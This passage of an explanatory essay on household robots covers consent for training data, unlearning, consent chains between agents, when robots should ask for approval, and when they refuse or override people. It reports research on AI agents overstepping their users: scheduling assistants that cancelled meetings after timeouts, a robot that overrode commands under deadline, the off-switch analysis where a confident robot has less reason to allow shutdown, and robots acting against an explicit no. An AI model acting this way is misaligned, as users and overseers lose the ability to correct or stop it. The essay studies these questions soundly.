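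1X says owners can opt out, and its own statement deserves more weight than a newspaper's paraphrase of an interview. But 1X can change a promise on a web page more easily than a contract, and under an opt-out policy it may use the data of owners who do nothing. When NEO reaches Europe, which 1X plans for 2027, the company will need clear consent or another legal basis for using the data.

Few ordinary households have been able to test any of this. 1X opened its Californian factory at the end of April 2026. Oitzman, an editor at the trade publication The Robot Report, wrote that the robots were going to research and to 1X's internal home-testing programme, and in *NEO Factory* 1X asks for more employees to take part. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, the first deliveries to private customers are due by the end of the year. The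 early testers therefore work for the company that wants their data, which makes it hard to know how freely they would refuse.

### Which flows fit the setting

No list of approvals covers every situation in a home. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), is one way to judge the situations a list leaves out. Under this theory, information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. Applying it means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared.

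Suppose the plumber mentions his bad back while he is under the sink. The owner may offer him a cushion and perhaps tell her husband. If the robot sends his remark to its manufacturer, the information and the person it describes are the same, but the recipient is new and the plumber was only making conversation. The theory counts this as a breach even if nobody was harmed and the owner had ticked every consent box.

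Sedenberg and colleagues describe a similar change in who receives the data. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease uses a memory robot in a medical study under her doctor's supervision, then buys one to use at home. The robot may learn the same things about her in both settings. But US health privacy law applies to care providers and insurers, not to the makers of devices that people buy for themselves, so her medical information becomes consumer data.

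The theory gives clear answers where norms are clear, as between doctor and patient. It is harder to apply in homes, because people can use the same kitchen to host a party, care for someone sick and have a plumber in on the same day. People also have hardly any customs yet about what information household robots may pass on.

Some developers would like a language model to make these judgements. Dakota Sullivan, Shirley Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making* (2025). They wrote household scenarios based on contextual integrity, asked 450 people what the robot should do in them, and put the same questions to ten language models. The models' answers generally did not match people's well. Newer models may do better, but people disagree with one another, so a model that matched the average answer would still be wrong for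 some homes.

Wrongly allowing a recording is more serious than wrongly stopping one. If a model stops a recording unnecessarily, the manufacturer loses a few minutes of data, but if it allows one it should have stopped, the plumber may end up in a training set without consent. A developer could reasonably let such a model stop recordings, but not use its output in place of somebody's consent.

### A visitor during a training episode

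Suppose the kitchen robot is practising with wine glasses when the owner lets the plumber in. Its three cameras each take thirty images a second. If the software that checks the images for people needs half a second to notice him, the cameras will already have taken 45 images of him (3 × 30 × 0.5). The robot should therefore hold about the last ten seconds of images in temporary memory and save only those that have passed the check. It should also stop its arm for safety.

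Next, the software looks up the stored rule. The owner may have agreed to recordings of herself but not of visitors, so the robot must be able to tell her apart from them. Measuring a visitor's face to do this may itself require the visitor's consent. A cruder rule avoids the problem by treating everyone as a visitor unless they identify themselves, for instance with a phone they carry.

The robot can then stop recording, blur him or ask him. Stopping is the safest, though it wastes the attempt. Blurring saves the attempt but leaves his voice, his van through the window and possibly his reflection in the oven door in the recording. Blurring works best on the robot, because images sent to the manufacturer's servers for blurring leave the house unblurred. But the robot's computer may be less powerful than those servers and so run a less accurate detector.

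If the robot asks, it should say what the recording is for and who will see it. If the plumber agrees, the software logs his consent with the date and purpose. If he refuses or doesn't answer, it deletes the temporary images and leaves recording off. Before recording again, it has to judge whether he has left, which is difficult if he is lying under the sink, mostly out of view. Waiting for the owner to confirm that he has left would be more reliable than waiting until the camera no longer detects a person.

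Recordings that leave the house need protection from the people who handle them. The manufacturer can encrypt them, limit who may open them and log each time someone does. Such a log might have shown iRobot which contractors had opened the Roomba testers' pictures, although it wouldn't have stopped anyone from photographing a screen. The robot should also log its own decisions, with entries such as "14.10, person detected, recording stopped, 45 images deleted". Even this entry reveals that someone visited and when, so the robot should keep it in the house and delete it after a while.

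All of this depends on how well the software detects people. If 1,000 homes each have 20 visitors and the software misses 1% of them, 200 people enter the training data without being asked. A second check before upload would catch some of them, but probably not 99%, because a person the first program misses, such as someone half hidden by a door, is likely to be hard for the second to detect too.

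The precautions also change what the robot learns. If it discards every episode in which a visitor appears, it gets little practice at working around people it doesn't know. Blurring the visitors instead preserves some of that training data, but a policy trained on blurred figures may behave differently when the camera shows people clearly. Recordings of paid actors who have agreed to walk through a test kitchen would be better training data.

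### Taking consent back

If the plumber agrees but changes his mind a month later, the manufacturer can delete his video. By then the policy may have been trained on it. Each training step adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and every later step builds on the earlier ones, so no separate part of the policy came from him. The lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar, when discussing NEO, that training on personal data is hard to undo completely.

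One sure way to remove the plumber's video from a model is to retrain the model from the beginning without it. If the model was pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of recordings, removing a single video this way takes a great deal of computing. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a method that needs less. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a recording, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it.

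With ten equal parts, handling one withdrawal takes about a tenth as much computation as full retraining, but the saving shrinks quickly. After 30 withdrawals spread at random, any given part has only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of being untouched, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. Combining the models' answers is also awkward for a robot. If five models steer left around a wine glass and five steer right, averaging their answers sends the robot straight into it.

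Other methods adjust the model's weights after training until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. They need less computation, but the result can be superficial. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), tested language models treated this way. With methods designed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget, and 83% after they were compressed to a lower numerical precision. Developers often compress models this way to fit them onto a robot's own computer.

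It is also hard to prove that unlearning has worked. Developers can test whether a model reproduces the deleted material, or whether it responds to a deleted recording as it does to its training data, but these tests can miss traces that remain. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that training with and without a particular example can lead to the same weights, so nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a company has removed that example. In 2026, a manufacturer can still show an auditor which recordings it used, that it retrained without the plumber's, and that certain tests found no trace of him.

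How much this matters to him depends on the model. A policy that outputs only joint movements can't display his face, and may retain only a slight change in how it moves near people from his visit. A world model is more worrying because it generates images. SMARTmania reports that 1X's world model, introduced in January 2026, makes a short video of a task and then converts the video into movements. Such a model, if trained on video from homes, might reproduce parts of that video.

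Regulators have sometimes required stronger measures. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures, and pictures it had kept after people closed their accounts. A manufacturer could avoid much of this trouble by waiting, say, 30 days before training on new recordings. Anyone who withdrew consent within that time could have their data removed completely, and people who withdrew later would at least have known the deadline.

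### When one robot passes the answer to another

Withdrawing consent is harder still if the robot has already shared the recording. A kitchen robot might send images to the hub that runs the house, and the hub might use an outside AI assistant to interpret them. The owner gave consent to the robot, but the assistant has no record of that, only of receiving images from the hub.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) analyses how agreement weakens along such a chain. Most of its examples concern permission for physical actions. In one, a resident tells a hub to "keep the house tidy". The hub assigns the kitchen to a cleaning robot and has it arrange with a delivery robot to dispose of expired food. Each step is a fairly reasonable interpretation of the previous one, but the resident never agreed to have anything thrown away.

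He identifies four causes. The original wording may be vague, and each machine interprets it again. Later machines don't receive the conditions that came with it. The person may have changed her mind since. Some actions can't be undone, which makes the other three causes more serious. All four apply to data. For example, a robot can't take back an image that someone else has copied.

His remedy starts with a written record that travels with the request. It lists who agreed, to which actions, in which places, between what times and with what exceptions, and whether the agreement may be passed on. By default it may not be, unless the person says otherwise. For the plumber's video, the record might allow training on grasps in the kitchen until December, exclude sound, and forbid sharing, so the hub would have no authority to forward the video.

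A log records each handover, and the software compares what the last machine thinks it may do with what the person agreed to:

scope creep = 1 − (uses assumed that the person agreed to ÷ all uses assumed).

If the outside assistant assumes it may use the images in five ways but the owner agreed to only two, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The measure weights all uses equally, so an extra use for advertising counts the same as an extra use for finding the sink.

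Haklidir also proposes a score for deciding when a robot should ask a person for consent again. It is a weighted sum of four factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how irreversible the action is, how long ago the person agreed, how many handovers there have been and how vague the person's words were. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. In his hospital example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance", and three hours later the third robot in a chain is about to give the patient medicine. The values are 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for the delay, 0.6 for the handovers and 0.3 for the vague wording, which gives a score of 0.495.

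This exceeds the chosen threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask. The score for moving a pillow is 0.215, so the robot carries on without asking.

The weights and the threshold are illustrative, and small changes reverse the answer. If the robot gave the medicine immediately after the patient agreed to daily care, the delay would add nothing and the total would fall below the threshold, to 0.42, even though the patient still hadn't agreed to medicine. The written record catches this case, because medicine isn't on its list of actions. Haklidir also has a fixed rule that the most irreversible actions always need a new answer from the person, whatever the score. These two checks look more dependable than the sum, though Haklidir illustrates the framework with scenarios and hasn't tested it on working robots.

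Applied to data, the fixed rule would require asking again before a recording enters a training set, because that step is the hardest to reverse. If the plumber changes his mind, the kitchen robot could use the handover log to find every machine that received his video and tell each one to delete it. Machines outside the manufacturer's control may not delete it, which is a good reason to leave the last entry in the record at "no".

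## Waiting for permission before acting

The robot has to decide what to do about the lasagne, whatever the owner has agreed to about her data. It can wait for her approval, go ahead unless she objects within a veto window, or act first and report afterwards. These arrangements give similar results if she is in the kitchen and paying attention, but very different results if she isn't.

| Arrangement | She doesn't answer | She answers late | She answers without paying attention |
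|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-first | The lasagne stays on the counter | The robot acts late, perhaps after something has changed | A careless yes puts dinner in the bin |
| Veto window | The lasagne goes in the bin | Her "no" comes too late | She half-hears the announcement and lets it pass |
| Act, then report | The lasagne is already in the bin | She can complain, or undo what can be undone | She skips the report, and the robot may repeat the mistake |

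Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar (2021), in *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework*, describe robots that ask for help when their confidence drops. They recommend that designers choose a "no-response" strategy for each task. The robot might wait, ask again, do something else, or treat silence as a yes or a no after a set time. However, their framework assumes that the person is ready and able to help whenever the robot asks, and this can't be guaranteed in any household.

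### What an answer is worth

Let *U* be the value to the owner of throwing the lasagne away. It is positive if the food has gone off and negative if she was saving it for dinner, and the robot doesn't know which. Leaving the lasagne alone has a value of 0. If the robot acts without asking, the average result is E[*U*], the possible values of *U* weighted by their probabilities. If it asks the owner and she always judges correctly, she says yes when *U* is positive and no when it is negative. The average result is then E[max(*U*, 0)], minus any value lost by asking.

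Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Then, before any cost of asking:

- acting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- asking yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The answer is worth 6, which is exactly the average harm that her refusals prevent.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without oversight, switch itself off, or say what it intends and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. The paper proves that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

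Real people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, she approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Asking then yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

If interrupting the owner also subtracts 1 from the value of asking, asking is better than acting only when 6 − 13*e* is more than 1, so *e* must be below about 0.38. Answering by coin toss would give an error rate of 0.5, so she only needs to be somewhat more accurate than chance for her answer to be worth having.

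Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model people as making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person approves is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the owner would approve the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and asking would yield about 4.4 on average before subtracting the penalty for asking.

They also show that asking an unreliable person can be worse than acting. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need to balance how uncertain a robot is. A robot that is very sure of what people want, and knows they are irrational, has less reason to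 let them switch it off, while one that is very unsure defers so often that it is of little use.

The robot's calculation is only as good as its probabilities, and it can be sure of them and wrong. Suppose it puts the chance that the owner wants the lasagne at 5%, when it is really 30%. By its own estimate, acting yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and asking a perfect judge yields the same, 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If it doubts her judgement even slightly, it will act. Acting really yields 1, while asking her would have yielded close to 6.

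The Off-Switch Game doesn't include delay, but it is easy to add. If the owner errs 10% of the time and asking reduces the payoff by 1, asking yields 7 − 1.3 − 1 = 4.7, which is 3.7 more than acting without asking. If each minute of waiting subtracts another 0.2, asking is still better as long as she answers within about 18 minutes. With a pan that is about to boil over, waiting might cancel out that advantage in a few seconds, and the robot would do better to turn down the heat and tell her afterwards.

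She may also never notice the question. The table is based on the assumptions that she notices half the time, that 10% of her answers are wrong, and that each question or announcement from the robot counts as a loss of 1 to her. The severity of the mistake varies across the table, and the value of reporting afterwards is calculated as if she could no longer do anything about the mistake.

| Arrangement | Mistake costs 2 | Mistake costs 20 | Mistake costs 40 |
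|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-first | 2.12 | 1.85 | 1.55 |
| Veto window | 5.32 | 2.35 | −0.95 |
| Act, then report | 6.40 | 1.00 | −5.00 |

Each arrangement is the best in one column. When a mistake does little harm, such as putting a clean plate in the wrong cupboard, asking is mostly a nuisance. The veto window does best in the middle column because acting is still slightly better on average than doing nothing, so the robot gains a little when she misses a question. When a mistake has a penalty of 40, acting on silence does more harm than good, and only the approval-first robot has a positive average. Silence should therefore count as a yes only if the robot would be right to act without an answer.

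### How a robot can tell that it should ask

These calculations need good probabilities, but the language models that many robots now use for planning are often confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system developed at Princeton and Google DeepMind that corrects for this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The method measures how confident the model tends to be in the right answer and uses this to set a threshold, rather than trying to make the model's confidence accurate.

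In KnowNo, the language model first writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which one is right. Its probability for each letter serves as a confidence score. (The probability of a whole written sentence would be a poor score, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length.)

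To set the threshold, the developers collect a few hundred situations for which they know the right answer. For each, they record 1 minus the model's confidence in that answer, so a high number means the model had little confidence in the right answer. With 400 situations and a target success rate of 85%, they sort the numbers from low to high and take the 341st, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If that number is 0.92, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

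Suppose the owner says "deal with the lasagne", and the model gives 0.55 to the fridge, 0.33 to the bin, 0.06 to leaving it where it is and the remaining 0.06 to the other two options. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks "fridge or bin?" If the fridge had scored 0.95, only that option would have passed, and the robot would have put the lasagne there without asking.

The robot is guaranteed to complete at least the target share of new tasks, including those where a person helps. However, an unlucky set of 400 situations could produce a bad threshold. If the developers aimed at exactly 85%, about one set in a hundred would lead to a true completion rate of about 81% or lower. Ren and colleagues therefore aim higher than the target to be 99% sure of reaching it.

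For tasks with several steps, the threshold is based on the model's lowest confidence in a right answer at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. A separate 85% guarantee for each of ten steps could leave only about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of getting them all right.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- New situations come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold.
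- The person answers truthfully and correctly.
- The text given to the language model describes the objects in the room accurately.
- The robot can carry out whatever action it settles on.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots against a simpler method, which adds options from most to least confident until their combined confidence passes a fixed level. They set that level so both methods would get about the same share of plans right. One robot sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences, and another worked at a counter in an office kitchen.

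| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, all trials |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | None |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | None |

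Robots succeeded much more often when they could ask questions, and KnowNo matched the simpler method's success with fewer questions. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. Ren and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, for example by hiding some of the person's preferences from the robot, so a robot might ask fewer questions in a household. In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover errors in carrying out the plan, such as dropping an object.

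A weaker language model leads to more questions rather than more mistakes. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still reached its target in the kitchen tasks but would have asked for help 86% of the time. The language models of 2026 are far stronger than either of those tested, so a robot using one should be able to ask less often. But no model can work out which of two bowls the owner means if nothing in the room or in her words indicates it.

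Later work addressed some of KnowNo's weaknesses. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac had the language model use similar past cases to reason about what was ambiguous or unsafe before choosing an option. This reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the statistical guarantee. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the assumption that new situations resemble old ones. The method adjusts its threshold during use, based on whatever corrections people give, so a robot starts asking for more help when its owner changes her habits.

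KnowNo's threshold also gives every mistake the same weight, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts no more than putting an apple core in the wrong bin. A robot could meet its 85% target even if the other 15% included every dangerous case. The robot will also interrupt the owner to choose between two equally good shelves, unless the developers mark both as acceptable. A sensible design would use KnowNo's method to find the plausible actions, then ask only if choosing the wrong one would matter.

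### Asking someone to take over

A robot may correctly identify which glass to pick up and still be likely to drop it. It then needs a person to take over the controls, not just give permission. HG-DAgger, the driving system that Kelly and colleagues tested, required a person to watch all the time and decide when to take over. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person to take over, so the person can do other things or look after several robots.

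The robot requests a takeover if its situation is too novel or too risky. To measure novelty, the software trains several policies on different samples of the same demonstrations and checks how much their commands differ. The commands will tend to differ more for an unfamiliar decanter than for a plate that all the policies were trained on. To measure risk, another neural network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state, counting success for less the longer it would take. The risk is 1 minus this estimate.

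The robot needs to measure both novelty and risk because a familiar situation can still be difficult. It may have lowered a hundred wine glasses into the same narrow slot and still break one in ten. The policies would agree on what to do, so novelty would be low, but the estimated risk should be high.

The person hands back control under a stricter rule. Her commands and the robot's have to be close to each other, and the risk has to be below its median in the situations the robot has visited. If the same threshold applied in both directions, control could pass back and forth every few seconds. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

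burden = number of takeovers × (time lost in switching + length of a takeover).

If switching adds 20 time steps to the burden of each takeover, four takeovers of 50 steps give a total burden of 4 × (20 + 50) = 280. Eight takeovers of 25 steps involve the same amount of driving but give 8 × (20 + 25) = 360.

The supervisor sets a budget for requests, such as 5% of time steps. The software sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk, each at the level that only the top 5% of past scores exceeded. Since exceeding either threshold can trigger a request, the robot could go over budget, making up to twice the budgeted number of requests if novel and risky situations never coincide.

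Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate task that needed concentration. With their method, the people did 58% better at their own task and the robots did 80% better at theirs than with the next best method. The sample was small, but the result fits the idea that supervisors work better when they don't have to watch constantly. The method depends on the supervisor coming when a robot calls. If she might not come, the robot needs a safe way to wait.

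### When nobody answers

The Electric Elves were software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used in its daily work from 2000. Each assistant could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer him for presentations and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how an early version used its user's past choices to learn when to decide for him and when to ask. If it asked and he didn't reply within a time limit, it went ahead with its own decision.

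One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after such a timeout. After another timeout, an assistant volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A different assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each postponement followed the rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the other people waiting.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single handover with a fixed time limit was too rigid, so they had the software plan a sequence of transfers of control in advance. An assistant might ask its user for a decision, wait a few minutes, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to give him more time, ask again, and decide for itself only if he still hadn't answered. The software chose the sequence by weighing how likely the user was to reply, how much better his decision would be than its own, and how much the wait would inconvenience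 everyone else. The penalty for postponing grew with each repetition, which favored stopping after one or two.

The kitchen robot could apply the same idea by putting the lasagne in the fridge. This is easy to undo and stops the food from getting worse, so the robot can wait to ask again until the owner comes out of the shower. A robot often doesn't have to choose strictly between waiting and acting, because it can do something harmless that keeps both options open.

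*Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009) opens with the example of a robot that has a plan to save a mission but can't reach its leader for permission. The experiment tests a related case where the leader is present but busy and time is running out. Ten students each led a mission to survey rocks on a planet. They solved multiplication problems, which stood in for measuring the rocks, while directing a robot to find a spot from which it could transmit their results. Each run lasted four minutes, and the mission failed if nobody transmitted the data in time.

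In half of the runs, the robot did only what the student told it to. In the other half, its goals of finding a spot and transmitting became more urgent as time passed, until they outranked its goal of obeying commands. If necessary, it began searching by itself after 150 seconds and transmitting after 195. It also explained what it was doing, for instance by saying that time was running out.

| Average per student (three runs of each kind) | Obedient robot | Robot that took the initiative |
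|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Correct answers | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Rating for "helpful" (1 to 9) | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Rating for "appeared to disobey" (1 to 9) | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The robot that took the initiative saved most of the missions, and the students gave about a third fewer commands. They may also have calculated more accurately with it, though chance could explain that difference. Nine of the ten students had at least one command refused, yet on average they rated the two robots as equally disobedient.

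The experiment favoured the robot, which always knew what the mission required and was always right to take over. Schermerhorn and Scheutz did not test a robot whose initiative does harm, which they left for a later study. They also used a simulated robot on a screen, and suggest that people might be less relaxed about one in the same room. The result supports acting without permission when there is a real deadline and the goal is beyond doubt, conditions that the lasagne example does not meet.

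### How much say people want

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people, all under 35 and most of them women, to imagine four household robots. One was fully autonomous, one learned from its user's demonstrations, a professional operator controlled the third remotely, and the user controlled the fourth remotely. The participants rated how in control each robot would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures below come from the statistical model Yang and colleagues fitted to these ratings, for someone who has expressed no particular trust in outsiders.

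| Robot | Predicted sense of control |
|---|---|
| The user controls it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts alone, as the user taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional operator controls it | 1.4 |

A stranger's involvement reduced people's sense of control more than the robot's autonomy did. For difficult chores, 1X offers to have an employee operate the robot remotely. This arrangement would score badly on sense of control, although people who trusted the operator rated it about 1.25 points higher.

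The participants also ranked the robots for specific chores. For watering plants and fetching the mail, most preferred a robot that acted alone, usually one they had taught. For keeping a sick mother company or feeding a dog, they preferred to control the robot themselves but disagreed about the second choice. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, they strongly preferred to be in control and ranked the fully autonomous robot last.

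None of the four robots asked for approval before acting, so the study can't show whether people would have accepted a robot that did so in place of one they steered by remote control. The results do suggest that people want more control as the risk rises, which matches the earlier calculation. But some participants ranked the remote-controlled robot lower because they doubted their ability to steer it.

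Retzer and Niessen (2026), in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, interviewed 20 workers in Germany, ten of them in care and five each in hospitality and manufacturing. The workers' views on who should make decisions covered nearly all of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. One care worker wanted a robot that did nothing until she gave an order and then reported back for the next one. A manufacturing worker said, "The more autonomous, the better." On average, care workers wanted robots to have the least autonomy.

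The workers agreed more about what should happen after the decision. In manufacturing and care, they mostly wanted the robot to do the task by itself, within limits, and to report only if asked, which is roughly level 8. Some suggested involving a person in everything at first and giving the robot more freedom as it proved reliable.

Retzer and Niessen held the interviews in 2024. None of the workers had relevant experience working with robots, so their answers are expectations that a month with a real robot could change. Still, the distinction they drew is useful for designers. Someone who wants to decide whether the lasagne goes in the bin may not want the robot to ask which hand to use or whether it may open the lid.

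### Whether more approvals make a robot safer

Asking more questions prevents more mistakes only if people pay as much attention to the fortieth question as to the first. Approval fatigue is when people begin to approve requests without looking because they have already approved so many.

The closest evidence from robots concerns the effort of giving approval. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) analysed what people said about two robots that feed their users. One robot, WAFFLE, uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing and speech, and brings the next bite when the person seems ready. Seventeen people, two of whom had motor impairments, compared it with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that ran on a timer. In all seven relevant comments about effort, people said that WAFFLE reduced it, and in 11 of the 15 about control,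 they described feeling in control.

People can therefore feel in control without approving every bite, at least when the robot interprets their behavior correctly. When WAFFLE failed to detect that someone was still chewing, that person had to watch it more closely. The researchers were also assessing their own systems, and one person classified the comments for each. The study doesn't measure whether people who approve every bite become careless about it. A pause in chewing is a reasonable cue for offering a spoonful, but a robot shouldn't treat it as permission to throw away the rest of the meal.

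Stronger evidence of fatigue comes from other machines. Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing a phone app. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly to an alarm if they had recently heard many that required no action. The hospital study comes closest to showing that the number of interruptions affects the response, although busy shifts could explain some of the pattern.

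If the owner in the earlier example approves without looking in a share *a* of cases, asking is worth 7 − 6*a* on average, because each careless yes turns an answer worth 7 into an unsupervised action worth 1. After subtracting 1 for the trouble of asking, the robot should still ask about something as risky as the lasagne as long as *a* is below five-sixths.

But if a routine action has only a 3% chance of going wrong, acting yields 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 9.1, while asking someone who never makes a mistake yields 9.7 − 1 = 8.7. Asking is therefore worse than acting even if the owner gives the question her full attention, and it also leaves her with less attention for the next one.

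Suppose a user reads ten requests a day carefully and approves the rest unread. The robot takes 40 actions a day, four of them harmful. If it asks about all 40 and she reads ten at random, she catches one harmful action on average. If it asks only about the ten it rates as riskiest, and those include all four harmful actions, she catches all four. Even if the robot's ratings are less accurate, the shorter list does better as long as it includes at least two of the four, though the robot will carry out any it leaves out without asking.

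More approvals can therefore make a robot less safe, although nobody appears to have shown this directly with a household robot. Asking less often can also be dangerous, because a robot won't ask about a risk it underestimates. A designer can guard against this with a few fixed rules, such as always asking before discarding food or touching medicine, however confident the robot is. The owner can give standing permission for plates and cutlery, and the robot can save minor questions for one conversation in the evening.

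People who work with AI software agents seem to approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many of them had switched from approving each step to supervising the agent as it worked. A programmer can usually reverse a bad edit after interrupting, but the owner of a kitchen robot can save a lasagne from the bin only if she is watching and stops the robot within a few seconds.

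## When a robot should refuse or override a human decision

A kitchen robot can sometimes catch a mistake made by the owner who supervises it. If she reaches to switch on a hob with a tea towel on it, the robot's cameras may show that her decision is a bad one. How the robot should respond depends on how sure it can be, how serious the harm would be and how much choice its response leaves her.

### Five acts and the choice each one leaves

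People often use "disobedience" or "override" for any of five different acts. The table ranks them by how much choice they leave the owner, from most to least.

| Act | At the hob | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The robot tells her about the towel | Anything she could do before |
| Refusing | She asks the robot to switch on the ring, and it declines | Switch it on herself |
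| Limiting a command | She asks for full heat, and it sets the lowest | Have part of what she wanted |
| Taking over | It turns off the ring she has just switched on and moves the towel | Object, and take back control |
| Acting against an explicit no | She tells it to leave the hob alone, and it cuts the power anyway | Nothing, unless she can stop the robot |

Limiting, taking over and acting after a person has said no all count as overrides, while warning and refusing don't. If the robot takes over by moving the towel when she hasn't noticed it, she would probably be glad. Once she has said "leave it", the robot can no longer assume that.

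The ranking assumes that the user can manage without the robot. If she can't move her arms and the robot refuses to bring her a drink, its refusal decides whether she gets one. Limiting can also take away more than it seems to, because people may not notice it. If a powered wheelchair halves the speed its user asks for without telling her, she may blame the battery, whereas she could argue with an open refusal.

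People can dislike having a robot override their decision even when the result is just as good. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Mayol-Cuevas, 2022) describes two experiments with handheld robots, which are motorised tools with knowledge of the task. In one, a user laying out red and black tiles reached for a black tile that the pattern didn't need. The robot refused to pick it up and pointed to the red stack. In the other, the robot predicted from the user's gaze where she wanted to put a block, then deliberately put it in a different place that was equally correct. Users found this frustrating, as the researchers had intended.

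Planning software can also refuse or choose another course. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares two kinds of simulated aircraft that have orders to stay out of danger zones. One kind stops when it breaks this rule and waits for a new command, while the other reroutes around the zone and carries on. Rerouting suits a user who cares only about the destination, but she no longer chooses the route.

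### Tests for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five tests that a command has to pass before a robot accepts it:

1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to?
3. **Priority and timing.** Can it do it right now?
4. **Social role.** Does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to?
5. **Permissibility.** Would doing it break a norm?

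A kitchen robot with a broken gripper fails the test of capacity, and one that is stirring a sauce may fail the test of timing. Neither can comply, at least for now. Only the tests of role and permissibility let a robot refuse something it could do, such as opening the owner's safe for the plumber or putting bleach in the soup.

Briggs and Scheutz expressed role and permissibility as a logical rule. The robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to do otherwise. Their example has a single norm, which permits any robot to decline an unsafe action, meaning one that could harm someone, including the robot.

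In a demonstration of the rule, a small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a surface and a person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave this as the reason. When he repeated the command, it objected that walking forward was unsafe. He then promised to catch it and gave the command again, and it walked.

This kind of refusal leaves the person a lot of choice, because the robot will comply if given a good reason. But the robot had no way to check the promise, so anyone whose commands it accepts could persuade it to walk off a table with a false promise. The word "possibly" is also too broad for a kitchen, where carrying a glass could possibly harm someone. Briggs and Scheutz avoid this problem by programming in specific hazards, such as missing support, but this protects people only from hazards that a developer has foreseen. They present the system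 as a proof of concept and had not yet tested it systematically.

### Five steps at a road crossing

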